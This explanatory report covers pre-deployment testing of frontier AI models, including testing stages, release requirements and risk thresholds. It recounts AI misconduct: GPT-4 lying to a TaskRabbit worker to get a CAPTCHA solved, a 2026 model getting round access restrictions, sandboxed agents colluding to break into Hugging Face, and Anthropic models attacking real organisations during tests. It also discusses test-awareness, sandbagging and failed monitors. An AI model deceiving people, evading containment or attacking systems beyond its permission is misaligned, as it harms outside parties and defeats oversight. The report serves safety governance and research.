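# Pre-deployment testing of frontier AI systems: stages, release requirements and the risk that testing makes release routine

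## What pre-deployment testing is and who does it

Pre-deployment testing takes place before a developer makes an AI model available for use. Testers look for dangerous abilities (such as breaking into computers), unreliable behaviour, and weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse. Developers run most of these tests themselves. Outside evaluators and government bodies run some, mostly by agreement with the developer and on tight schedules.

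### Frontier models and their deployment

Pre-deployment testing centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at their time. A single general-purpose model can write prose, answer chemistry questions, produce computer code and operate a computer. The models that count as frontier change as capabilities improve, so OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023 but would not count as one today. Sixteen AI companies accepted a similar relative definition at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text.

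*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a frontier model in stages. They first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but still needs refining. Post-training prepares it for use, either through further training on chosen examples or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Developers then combine the model with other parts, such as a chat window, web search and filters, to make a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface and tools.

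The model changes throughout development, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Engineers save copies during training, called checkpoints, which testers can examine separately. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes automatic tests that OpenAI built to compare checkpoints of GPT-4 (a system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results). A result for the model alone may not hold for the whole system, because a filter can block an answer that the model would otherwise give, and a web browser can add abilities that the model lacks on its own. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, according to Bengio and colleagues, so testing is part of development and not only a final check on a finished product.

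Deployment, or release, means making a model available for use. It is external if customers or the public get access, and internal if only the developer's own staff and systems do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code or start new training runs, none of which an outside customer's chatbot can do. A public release brings user complaints, independent research and press coverage, whereas outsiders learn about internal use only what the company chooses to disclose.

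"Pre-deployment" is ambiguous because it can mean before internal use or before public release. Tests that finish the day before a public launch come before external deployment, but the developer's staff may have been using the model for months by then. The ambiguity will matter more if the most advanced future systems are used first inside the companies that develop them, as forecast in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment.

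### Three kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do. A common format at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, is the "capture the flag" challenge from computer security. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, give the model software tools, and see whether it can break in and retrieve the text. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a review of the institute's first year, stresses that the outcome depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools or extra training. It says the institute had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have come close to the most that a motivated attacker might achieve.

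Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do in use, rather than what it is able to do. One example is testing for hallucination, the field's term for inventing facts. Testers give the model an article, ask for a summary, and look for statements that the article doesn't support. In OpenAI's tests of this type, the launch version of GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding hallucinations. On questions without a source text, the improvement was 19 points.

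Testers attack a model's safeguards to see whether they hold. For example, a tester might ask the model for help planning an attack on a crowd. If the model refuses, the tester rewords the request, splits it into innocent-looking pieces or presents it as part of a story, and keeps trying until the model complies or the tester runs out of ideas. People who do this work are called a "red team", a term for a group that takes the attacker's side to find flaws.

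The three are easy to confuse. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still be able to, so a refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards but almost none about its abilities. For this reason, OpenAI based its discussion of GPT-4's risks mainly on an early version with minimal protections, and AISI's testers sometimes deliberately break a model's safeguards before measuring what it can do. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a study of evaluation, further distinguishes what a model can do under any conditions at all from what it can do under specific conditions.

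One episode from the GPT-4 tests falls under two of the headings. Testers had the model message a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and ask for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle. The episode is fairly strong evidence of capability, since one success is enough to show that something is possible, but weak evidence of behaviour, since a tendency is a rate and can't be estimated from a single conversation. OpenAI also said that it had picked the system card's examples for illustration.

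Testers gather evidence in several ways, each with drawbacks. Automated question sets, often graded by another AI model, test a wide range of material in days, but AI Security Institute staff warn against basing strong claims on them alone. Expert red teams go deeper but usually try each scenario only once. Studies of human "uplift" compare people who have the AI model's help with people who have, say, only an internet search. These studies come closest to measuring real harm, but they are too slow to run for every danger.

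### Measuring a model and testing it against a requirement

The 29-point result is useful for judging whether GPT-4 improved on its predecessor. Whether GPT-4 invents facts rarely enough for release depends on how much invention is acceptable. The test contains no information about that, so even a more precise figure would not settle the question.

A requirement is a condition, fixed before testing, that a model must meet to move to the next stage. For example, a company could require that no more than 2 summaries in 100 contain a made-up statement, tested on the exact version it means to launch. If more do, the launch waits until a repaired version meets the limit. Under this requirement, a score of 1 is a pass and a score of 5 is a failure, and everyone knows the consequence of each beforehand. The limit has to be set before testing because a company that has already seen a score of 5 could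 set the limit at 6 so that the model passes.

Most disputes about pre-deployment testing concern the difference between measuring a model and testing it against a requirement. A measurement gives only a result, and deciding whether to release the model also takes a limit to compare that result with. A requirement sets that limit, so the test ends in a pass or a failure. People often make release decisions from results alone, but they then choose the limit themselves, in their heads or in a meeting, and outsiders can't check whether it was the same limit as last time.

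A requirement does not guarantee good judgement either, because the limit may be too lax or the test may measure the wrong thing. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that a measuring instrument must give consistent results and predict performance outside the laboratory. They find that benchmarks, the fixed question sets used in AI research, predict this performance poorly, although developers use them in deployment criteria. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure, because developers deliberately leave the uses of a general-purpose model open, whereas engineers can say fairly exactly what a car's brakes are for. The paper's comparison with the car industry is mildly encouraging, though, because regulators there set standards before they had a perfect measure. They began with drivers' errors, moved on to the "crashworthiness"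 of the vehicle, and in Europe later widened that idea to cover pedestrians and cyclists.

By its own account, AISI's work at the end of its first year was mostly measurement. Its staff judged the science too young for outside tests to serve as a "certification" that a system is safe. They said they aimed eventually to define in advance which results would count as crossing a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger protection or a halt. Without thresholds defined in advance, measurement still gives developers faults to repair and governments early warning, but it does not change who decides whether to release a system.

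The need for a rule is clearest when test results are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. That may well have been the right decision, but the same result could equally have supported a delay. A release requirement has to specify beforehand which response an inconclusive result calls for.

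### From GPT-4 to the Seoul commitments

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and gather money and other resources without human help. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, and tried it on component tasks such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, and hiding its traces.

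ARC found the model ineffective at the overall task, but OpenAI published large reservations about this finding. ARC could not give the model extra training for the task and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer inputs. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the launch version would need further experiments with that version and with ARC's own training. It launched the model in March 2023 without those experiments. OpenAI had also asked expert forecasters how the manner of the launch might affect racing between AI companies, and they predicted that delaying it another six months would reduce racing. That forecast also had no limit attached, and OpenAI did not delay the launch further.

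The episode shows that a developer can commission serious outside tests, report the tests' weaknesses honestly, and still leave readers unable to tell what finding would have stopped the release. None of this means the launch was a mistake, and OpenAI disclosed far more than it had to.

Governments became involved on 2 November 2023, when the British government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute to test new models before and after release (the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). According to its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would not be a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would not be responsible for release decisions. The United States and Singapore also set up testing bodies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for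 AI Safety*. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced something closer to requirements, at least on paper. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Under the agreement, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed these thresholds. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes a parallel agreement in which 27 nations undertook to develop shared thresholds.

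The companies' pledge was voluntary, however. Each company was to choose its own risk thresholds, with outside input, and judge for itself whether the remaining risk was below them. Between January and April 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society, and interviewees reported that evaluations may not always change company practice or release decisions. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before the summit, so they cannot show whether the commitments made a difference.

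### Who tests today

Developers are still by far the best placed to test their models. They have every checkpoint, can remove the safeguards at will, and can start testing long before anyone else knows that a model exists. But they also have a financial interest in the launch, and in 2023 the UK government noted that outsiders could not verify the results of companies' internal tests.

Independent evaluators work at a developer's invitation or under contract. METR, for example, was formerly ARC's evaluation team, according to its byline in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). Government bodies add knowledge that private testers lack, above all secret information about weapons and hostile groups. AISI does this in Britain and CAISI does it in the United States. By May 2026, CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft,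 xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026).

With so many testers involved, the order of testing matters, because a check that comes after a model is already running inside the company cannot prevent what happens there. It also matters which requirements the model should meet and who sets them. A harder question is whether the routine of testing itself makes release more likely. A launch that follows reassuring tests, like GPT-4's, does not settle this, because we would expect it whether the model passed tests that could have stopped its release or the tests were a formality. Telling these apart requires finding models that did badly and looking at what their developers did next.

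## The sequence of tests from training to general release

Testing a frontier model takes eight stages: forecasts before the training run, tests of checkpoints, tests of the finished model with its safeguards reduced, the start of internal use, tests of the safeguards, limited release, general release, and retesting after changes. The stages overlap, and developers return to earlier ones when they find a fault. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how members of that industry body time their tests. It is the companies' own account and contains mostly options for developers, with few requirements. The AI Security Institute has described the schedule from an outside tester's perspective.

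### Forecasts and checkpoints

In the first stage, researchers and safety assessors review plans for training runs before they begin and list the runs that need testing. They consider how much computation a run will use, whether it includes a significant improvement in the algorithms, what kinds of data the model will handle, and whether the company intends the model to be its next flagship. Some developers exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation from the dangerous-capability tests. If a run seems likely to go well beyond the current frontier, the assessors may also work out what threats the model could pose, and then recommend extra safeguards, closer monitoring or changes to the training data.

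The Frontier Model Forum gives no duration for this work, and it can go wrong in several ways. A small model trained mainly on biological sequences may be dangerous even when it is far below the computation limit, so the limit needs an exception for specialised models. Training plans also change midway, and nobody can yet reliably predict how a better benchmark score will translate into real-world ability.

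During training, engineers run quick automated tests on checkpoints and compare the results with the pattern of earlier models. They might use benchmark questions or perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. If scores rise about as expected, the model stays on the normal testing schedule. A sudden jump in a dangerous area calls for immediate investigation, and the developer may tighten security for the rest of the run. An unexpectedly low score should also be investigated, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming deliberately. The main weakness of checkpoint tests is that a half-trained model can fail questions it will answer easily after post-training, so a low score is weak evidence of safety.

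### Tests of the finished model

The most thorough capability tests start when training ends. Testers need the version of the model meant for release and a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests. The AI Security Institute also asks for the ability to turn safeguards on and off, permission to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's own testers.

Developers can then start with cheap tests and move on to expensive ones if necessary. For example, to assess whether a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, testers first compare its scores on biology benchmarks with those of an older model that the company judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, they can stop there. Otherwise they look for a bottleneck, a skill that novices need but lack, such as practical laboratory work, and test whether the model can supply it. If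 no bottleneck remains, they can run an uplift study in which novices carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the benchmark comparison takes days and the bottleneck tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks. It gives no figure for the simulations but calls them extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically rather than for every model. The AI Security Institute uses a similar sequence. Its automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results lead to one or two weeks of more manual tests, then to several weeks of expert red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies. A model that triggered every step would need about a month or more. The models that most need testing therefore take the longest to test, and a company that fixes its launch date before seeing the first results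 may not have left enough time.

This stage should produce a judgement on whether the model has any of the dangerous capabilities named in the developer's safety framework. The judgement can be wrong if a cheap test misses an ability that an expensive one would have found, and the institute considers it an open question how far cheap tests can replace expensive ones. To save time, its staff write and approve their experiments and draft the report before they receive the model. They have also considered doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but nobody has established how similar the two models must be for the results to carry over. A newer problem is that some models can tell when they are being tested, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda drawn up after a conference in Singapore, list among the behaviours that have become a major challenge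 to safety testing in practice.

### From internal use to retesting

Internal use often has no clear starting date. A few researchers try the model, then other teams adopt it for coding, and eventually much of the company may depend on it. If a model has shown a large jump in ability, the developer may restrict it to essential teams until safeguards and monitoring are in place. Internal use gives the developer evidence that short tests can't supply about how the model behaves in long, real tasks. But outsiders know little about how companies decide to begin internal use, who approves each expansion, or what would make a company stop.

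Tests of safeguards use the complete system, with its filters and monitors switched on. Some safety frameworks specify the protections a model must have once it reaches a dangerous capability. Others require a second assessment of the risk that remains after the protections are in place. The AI Security Institute allows several weeks for its deepest tests of safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one test of safeguards, in which the company recreated situations where a model had misbehaved and ran them again with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. The test covered only a small set of situations, all already known to the company, and the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way the second time.

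In a limited release, the developer gives access to red-teamers, trusted partners or a small share of users, or caps the number of requests each person can send. Testing may continue during this stage. Misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious danger only when access is wide, so giving access to a small group of known users adds little risk of that type. The developer can also change or withdraw the model quickly. This protects well against harm that grows gradually, but much less against sudden, severe harm, because the developer would withdraw the model only after the harm had occurred.

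Before general release, the company uses the accumulated test results to decide whether to launch the model or hold it back. It can reverse a launch if the model runs only on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can copy them. Others can also remove the safeguards fairly easily. Bengio and colleagues therefore want developers to test such models for the worst misuse they can devise, including deliberate retraining for harm, before publishing the weights.

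A model should be retested after any change that could make the old results wrong. The AI Security Institute's examples include adding a tool such as web search, allowing longer inputs, and offering a service that lets customers train the model further. It also includes changes outside the company. If independent researchers publish a better way to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools), a released model may become more capable even though the developer hasn't changed it. Retesting only after the developer's own updates would miss this.

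### Why a single test before launch comes too late

When METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* appeared in January 2025, many companies' safety policies focused on public release. The essay compares this with how regulators treat ordinary products. Crash tests make sense for cars because the main danger is to the people who will use them, and an unsold car in a factory threatens no one. A powerful AI model, however, can threaten the public while it is still on the developer's computers.

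METR describes three ways this could happen. Criminals or a foreign state could steal the model. Employees could misuse it, perhaps for ideological reasons, while nobody outside the company knew it existed. Or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, and this could begin during training.

Companies have to address each of these dangers by a different stage. A test before internal use could prevent misuse by staff, but it comes too late to prevent misbehaviour during training. The weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. METR points out that a company can end the risks of a public service by shutting it down, whereas the risk of theft lasts as long as the company has the weights, even if nobody is using them. Security against theft therefore has to be ready before training produces a model worth stealing.

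METR recommends that developers forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and that they not build models their safeguards couldn't handle. It wants dangerous-capability tests before widespread internal use "at a minimum". It also recommends better security, monitoring of internal use, public disclosure of how companies make these decisions, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It considers tests before launch probably necessary but insufficient.

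One argument for testing near launch is that many dangers depend on wide access. The Frontier Model Forum takes this view of misuse by people with few resources. But three months after METR's essay, it accepted that a model could be dangerous before deployment if it can act on its own, deceive its testers or greatly help a sophisticated attacker. The Forum and METR are fairly close in principle. They still disagree on whether earlier tests should be optional for the developer or a condition for going further.

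In early 2025 METR based its case mostly on reasoning about what future models might do. By August 2026 the largest developers were publishing evidence for part of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

### Harm during internal use and testing in 2026

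On 20 July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff had been given limited, monitored access, and the model did things that the existing pre-deployment tests had not revealed. The main problem was its persistence, as it often looked for ways around restrictions that would usually have made earlier models give up. During one internal evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's messaging service, but it got past the restrictions on outside access and posted them to a public website. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method and later used it.

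The company built new tests from these failures, trained the model to keep its instructions in view during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. OpenAI argues that the episode supports careful, gradual use, since no fixed set of tests would have predicted everything. That seems right, but the episode also shows that the tests before internal use were inadequate for this type of model, and that limited access kept the resulting harm low.

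A much more serious case came to light the same week. In early July, OpenAI ran a computer-security test on several models, chiefly an internal research model that it never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. It relied on a sealed test environment, or sandbox, to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but the sandbox failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

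Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's working systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The agents were trying to pass the test, and its design made matters worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some probably had no solution, and the agents had no good way to stop and report that.

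OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July and another alert the next day, the company repaired the affected service and restarted its security tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. The company had a system to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

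METR's figures are approximate. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover the warnings in May or OpenAI's response, so the account of those missed chances comes from OpenAI alone, although a company has little reason to invent such mistakes.

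The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of these runs, beginning in April, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's working data. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. It initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

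Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a poor record for accidental break-ins. The cause was different from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, Irregular, had left the connection open. The models mostly assumed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In four runs, the oldest of the three models involved kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped once it reached that conclusion. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging, but warns that three incidents under different conditions can't establish a trend.

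The 2026 incidents strongly support one part of METR's argument, because models did harm outsiders during testing. In OpenAI's case, the harm came mainly through a model that it never planned to release. The incidents are not evidence about theft or about misuse by employees.

### Containment before testing and a gate before internal use

The standard order of tests has a weakness in the middle, when testers remove a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. The model then runs in its most dangerous form before anyone has tested the safeguards that will later protect the public, so the test environment is the main protection. Anthropic's incidents happened because nobody had checked this environment properly, and OpenAI's happened because the environment could not contain the models.

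Requirements for containment should therefore come before the first capability test. Anthropic concludes that testers should have checked every route to the internet beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran, and that the same standards must apply to outside testing companies. One such requirement could be that no test starts until a second team has tried and failed to reach the internet from inside the environment. This would very probably have prevented Anthropic's three incidents, but it might not have prevented OpenAI's, because those agents used previously unknown flaws. For models that can do this, testers also need a second barrier in case the first fails, and someone with the authority to end the test.

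OpenAI has since adopted rules of this type. When its monitors raise the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule matters because staff know in advance what to do when nobody is sure. On 27 June the people on call had to use their own judgement, and they let the test continue. The company is also setting severity thresholds for training runs, which determine whether it contains a problem immediately, corrects it during training, or fixes it before the next run.

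The right strength of containment depends on what the model can do, but testers have to run the tests to find that out. Forecasts and checkpoint tests give them a rough estimate before the full tests begin. Since this estimate may be too low, testers should contain a model as if it were somewhat more capable than they expect, especially after a large jump.

Before staff use a model, the developer should hold a separate review to decide whether to allow that use, by how many people, with which permissions and under what monitoring. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that passing this review should allow only limited access at first, with wider access depending on what the monitors find. The review also has to cover models that the company will never sell. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of these, so a review triggered only by a planned launch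 would have missed it. OpenAI now plans to test for misaligned behaviour throughout a model's life, including in models that it uses only internally or to train other models.

### What earlier gates cost

Stricter controls delayed training within weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards good outputs, on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI said the engineering work had "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company was assessing jobs one by one before letting them resume, and that a significant number would remain paused until engineers had moved them to upgraded systems. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety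 Overhaul* (2026), an automatically generated summary, reports a temporary halt in training at Anthropic.

Much of this burden comes from adding controls late and in a hurry, and it would presumably be smaller for a company that built them in from the start. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that early testing can reduce the total work, because developers can plan their safeguards sooner. Some problems would remain. Monitors raise false alarms, and OpenAI had to adjust the first version of its monitor because it interrupted legitimate work too often. A tightly sealed environment is also less realistic, so a model's behaviour there may be less representative of its behaviour in use.

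Pauses also disrupt safety research. When Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests, it also stopped collecting measurements it needs to design safeguards. OpenAI's pause affected safety and alignment work, so the company gave that work priority when moving to the new systems. Strict requirements before internal use can delay the discovery of faults that appear only in real work.

These burdens are a good reason to vary the controls with the model's ability. A small experimental model that cannot find security flaws does not need the same containment as one that can. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra models, the rule also covers every other use with tools. A threshold like this spares most small experiments, but it relies on the developer to judge correctly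 and early whether a new model meets it.

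## How release requirements are set

OpenAI's monitoring rule applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the company's staff need a way to judge how capable a new model is. For every requirement, someone must similarly choose what to measure, which result is good enough and how sure the testers must be.

### The parts of a requirement

Suppose a company adopts this requirement: "We will open the chatbot to the public, with its filters on, only if expert testers get usable help with making a nerve agent in fewer than 1% of their attempts. If it fails, we will not launch until a repaired version passes."

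The harm in question is a poisoning by a small group with little training in chemistry. Testers should therefore imitate people with that level of training and judge whether such people could use the model's help, since instructions that a chemist could follow may be useless to a beginner.

A release requirement set for a public chatbot with filters doesn't cover publishing the model's weights, because anyone could then remove the filters. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires staff to assess a model again if they change how they offer it so much that the old reports no longer apply. Publishing the weights is one of OpenAI's examples of such a change.

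Testers measure what share of attempts to break the safeguards succeed. This is easy to count, but it may be the wrong measure. If 1% of attempts succeed and each is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of hours an expert needs to break the safeguards might be a better measure.

The requirement sets a limit of 1% but leaves out how confident the company must be that the true success rate is below it. If the testers make 100 attempts and all fail, the true rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would need 299 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 1%.

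The requirement also has no safety margin. Attackers will keep finding new methods after the launch, and some of them may be more skilled than the testers. To allow for this, the company could keep 1% as its highest acceptable rate but require the tests to rule out a rate of 0.5% or higher. That would take about 600 failed attacks in a row.

The final sentence requires the launch to wait for a repaired version if the system fails. Without that requirement, a bad result would only lead to a discussion.

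### Ability, risk and protection

The nerve agent rule is a safeguard requirement because it concerns how well the protections work. Most developers start instead with a capability threshold, which concerns what the model can do. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants start with a risk acceptance criterion, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be.

Capability thresholds are popular because testers can check them before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which reviews each stage of risk management, describes them as a substitute for measuring risk. The thresholds leave out how many people would attempt an attack, what other obstacles those people face, and how well the safeguards work. The danger from a given ability can therefore change while the model stays the same, for example if more companies that sell DNA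 start checking their customers' orders. The thresholds are also poorly suited to harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

A risk acceptance criterion limits the probability of harm itself. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators should reduce risks between those figures as far as is reasonably practicable. Such a criterion is hard to use in AI testing because no benchmark score converts directly into a probability of mass death.

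Safeguard requirements are easier to test, but they don't establish how much protection the danger calls for. A filter that stops 99% of harmful requests would be excessive for a model that can't do chemistry, and could be far too weak for one that can design new weapons.

Release requirements work best together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers first state the most risk they will accept. They should then link each level of dangerous ability to a level of protection, and explain why that protection keeps the remaining risk below the stated maximum. If they can't achieve the protection, they should pause. The explanation is the hard part because it has to connect a test score to real-world events.

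### A worked example

This example, with invented numbers, converts an accepted level of risk into a limit that testers can use. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If society accepts at most 0.01 more successes a year because of a new AI model, the total may rise to 0.03. Divided among 20 groups, that is a 0.15% chance each, so the model may multiply a group's chance of success by no more than 1.5.

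If N groups a year each succeed with probability p, and society accepts A additional successes a year, the highest permitted multiplier on p is 1 + A ÷ (N × p).

If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, accepting 0.01 more attacks a year means accepting 100 more expected deaths a year. Science can't determine whether that is too many, and the answer may depend on the model's benefits.

The other inputs are factual but may be very uncertain. The table shows how the permitted multiplier changes with these inputs when the accepted increase stays at 0.01.

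| Assumption | Groups a year | Chance of success without the model | Highest permitted multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 20 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| Half as many groups | 10 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Twice as many groups | 40 | 0.1% | 1.25 |
| Success ten times less likely | 20 | 0.01% | 6 |
| Success ten times more likely | 20 | 1% | 1.05 |

If experts can estimate the chance of success only to within a factor of ten in either direction, the right limit could be anywhere from 1.05 to 6. A model that doubled an attacker's chances would be far over a limit of 1.05 but well within a limit of 6.

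Using the middle estimate can allow too much risk. Suppose the experts consider success rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally likely. A multiplier of 1.5 would then add 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 successful attacks a year. The average is 0.037, almost four times the accepted increase of 0.01. To bring the average down to that level, the company would have to lower the multiplier to about 1.14. Most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the highest estimate is right, so a cautious company has to give that estimate a lot of weight even if it seems no more likely than the others.

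The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't lead more groups to attempt an attack. If five more groups tried because of it, the permitted multiplier would fall to 1.2. Ten more groups would use up the whole accepted increase, even if the model didn't improve any group's chance of success.

Testers can't stage a real attack, so they could run an uplift study, which compares how often people succeed at a harmless simulation with and without the model. If the permitted increase is 5 percentage points and 10% of novices succeed without the model, no more than 15% should succeed with it. This assumes that the model would help as much with the real attack as with the simulation. The study also has to be large. With 100 people in each group, a result showing no difference would still be compatible with a true increase of about 8 points. With the same result, ruling out an increase of 5 points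 would take about 280 people in each group.

Researchers have begun to do this with real estimates. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method in which analysts choose typical attacks, divide each into steps, and estimate how often attackers succeed at each step without AI. The analysts then use benchmark results and other indicators to estimate how much a model changes those figures, and combine the steps into an overall risk. Researchers have applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. Many of the inputs still come from expert judgement, so the results have the same weakness as the invented example. But the calculation shows which guesses matter most, and others can challenge them one at a time.

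### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets High and Critical capability thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. The company is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

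In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful weaknesses. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

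A model rates High for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It rates Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

A model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before external release. A model at the High level in any of the three areas also needs stronger security. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

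OpenAI's requirement has several parts of a good one. It states how large the harm would be, and the consequences of crossing a threshold are fairly clear. The 2021 baseline is useful because it stays fixed as AI models improve. OpenAI also tests the model with its strongest settings, the best available tools and almost no refusals, and even then treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

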